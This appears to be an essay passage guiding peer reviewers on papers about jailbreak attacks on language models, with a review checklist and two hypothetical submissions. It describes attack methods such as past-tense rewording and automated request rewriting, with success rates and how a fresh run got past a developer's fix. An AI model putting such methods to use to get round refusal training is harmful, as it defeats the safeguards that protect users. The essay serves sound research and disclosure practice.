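People who defend papers on single attacks have several good replies to Rando, some of which Rando collected. One is that researchers find it hard to predict which work will matter, especially their own, so reviewers should share the job of judging it. Another is that work on jailbreaks brings people into the field, and their combined knowledge may eventually lead to something more important. Rando largely agrees with the second but would prefer newcomers to start on more promising problems.

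Carlini and colleagues argue that documenting a vulnerability early lets people who build later systems avoid it, even if the first companies have already dealt with it. They add that a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and if it is simple, malicious people will probably find it too. Another research team discovered the same weakness in the APIs at about the same time.

General findings also depend on collections of individual ones. Peng and colleagues, for example, needed six known attack strategies to test how quickly a defence could adapt. *Jailbroken* (2023) acknowledged that developers had already updated their models against jailbreaks, but argued that a systematic analysis was still missing. Blocked attacks are good material for such an analysis, because researchers can explain why training failed even if the attack no longer works.

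*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), presented at ICML, points out that a benchmark can't cover attacks published after its release, and that new attacks don't count in measurements of robustness until someone turns the papers into working code. It also illustrates why competing for higher success rates is often meaningless. The past-tense attack has a reported rate of 88.0% and QueryAttack has 82.2%, but the first figure comes from GPT-4o and the second from GPT-4, with different sets of requests, so nobody can tell from them which attack is better.

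These are good reasons to make individual attacks public, but weaker reasons to give each one a full conference paper. A database entry, workshop paper or blog post would give defenders the same information sooner. An attack has a stronger case for a full paper if it shows something unexpected about how models learn. Changing a request to the past tense is a trivial trick, but it exposed an unexpected gap in refusal training. A second paper that did the same with another tense would need a stronger justification.

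Rando and colleagues suggest that authors state whether they are exposing a danger in a real product or advancing scientific understanding, and that reviewers judge the paper by that aim. If a paper on a fixed attack was meant to warn users of a product, the fix may have achieved most of that aim, and the paper's remaining value is as a record. If the aim was scientific, the fix matters much less, but the paper needs a well-defined question and an answer that holds beyond one product.

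### Five questions for the review

A reviewer can deal with most of these issues by asking five questions in order.

| Question | What to look for | A good reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Was the claim true when the authors measured it? | Dated records, a named model version, a checked judge, and results without the attack | The answers are useless, or the requests may have gone to another model |
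| Can anyone check it now? | Saved answers, and code that runs on a named open-weight file | Everything depends on the authors' word |
| What did the fix stop? | Replays, variants and a fresh run of the method, each with its own rate | "Patched" or "still vulnerable" on the strength of one prompt |
| What general knowledge remains? | A cause, a method or a measurement that is useful without the old product | The authors claim a class of weakness from one example |
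| Was the disclosure sound? | Dates, recipients, what the authors sent, and reports of any later variants | The authors plan to publish something that no affected developer has heard about |

If the original measurement was unsound, the other questions hardly matter. Reviewers should read some of the model's responses themselves, because *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) showed that common scoring methods often made jailbreaks look more effective than they were. A missing snapshot name is a real defect, but the authors may be able to recover the name from their logs.

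The reviewer shouldn't conclude that an attack on a hosted model is false just because nobody can repeat it, since the authors didn't choose to withdraw the model. To make up for this, the authors should provide stronger records and, if possible, a test on a model that people can download.

Reviewers should be careful about trying the attack themselves. Typing an unpublished prompt into a hosted chatbot sends it to the developer, which may break the conference's confidentiality rules. It could even lead the developer to block the attack, and the reviewer would then report its failure as a flaw in the paper. Before testing a hosted product, the reviewer should ask the chairs and find out whether the developer already has the prompt. It is usually better to test the open-weight model first.

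Reviewers should request only work that authors can do. At conferences like USENIX Security, authors have about a week to reply, which is enough time to score saved answers with another judge, calculate an interval, release the name of a model file or run a small test on an open-weight model. They can't run a missing baseline on a model that no longer exists. If the paper's claims depend on that baseline, the reviewer should say so and recommend rejection instead of requesting it.

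Reviewers need the most judgement when deciding whether readers can still learn enough from the paper to justify publishing it, and two reasonable reviewers may disagree. They should treat poor disclosure separately and raise it with the chairs, rather than quietly lowering the score for the science, because authors can often correct it before publication.

### A list of prompts and a method

Suppose a submission contains 60 handwritten prompts for a hosted model that its developer has since retired. The researchers tried each prompt on 50 harmful requests. On average, the prompts succeeded 70% of the time, and the best one succeeded on 42 requests (84%). Without the prompts, the requests succeeded 20% of the time. The researchers kept every answer, named the model snapshot and told the developer 45 days before submission. All 60 prompts failed on the model's successor.

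The average is believable, and reviewers can score the saved answers again. The claim about the best prompt is much weaker. If all 60 prompts really had a 70% success rate and the trials were independent, we would still expect the luckiest prompt to succeed on about 42 of the 50 requests. Testing the winner on new requests would have shown whether it was really better than the others, but the model is no longer available, so the authors should drop the claim.

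The failures on the successor show that it resists these 60 prompts, but not that the developer fixed anything, since the authors tried no variants and the successor may differ in many ways. Nor does the invented paper explain what the successful prompts have in common. A reviewer should recommend rejection as a full paper, and could suggest releasing the success rates as a dated record. The authors could still analyse their saved answers for a pattern and submit again. Starting from a list of prompts need not lead to rejection. Shen and colleagues also started from one, but they compared how it performed on several snapshots.

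Suppose another team submits a paper on a program that automatically rewrites harmful requests. In February, the program succeeded on 124 of 200 requests (62%) to a dated snapshot of a hosted model, while the plain requests succeeded 9% of the time. The team reported 20 examples to the developer in March. After the developer announced a fix in April, the old prompts succeeded on 3 of the 200 requests (1.5%), but new prompts from a fresh run of the program succeeded on 58 (29%). The program also succeeded on 116 of 200 requests (58%) to an open-weight model, and the team supplied the code and the exact model file.

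A reviewer runs the code on 100 of those requests and gets 54 successes. The four-point difference from the paper's 58% is well within chance, so the open-weight result holds up. The February rate still depends on the authors' records, but the reviewer now has less reason to doubt their code or their judge. Their tests also show that the fix stopped nearly all the reported prompts from working but cut the method's success rate by only about half, so neither "patched" nor "still broken" would be accurate.

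The authors should word their general claim carefully, because they have shown that the method works on two models, not on language models in general. They can no longer test one of the two in its original form, and they would need more evidence to say why the method works. These results are enough for a paper if the method is substantially new.

The disclosure is incomplete because the developer received the examples from March but has not been told about the new prompts that got past its fix in April. The reviewer should recommend acceptance on the condition that the authors report these prompts and give the developer a fixed period to respond before the paper appears.
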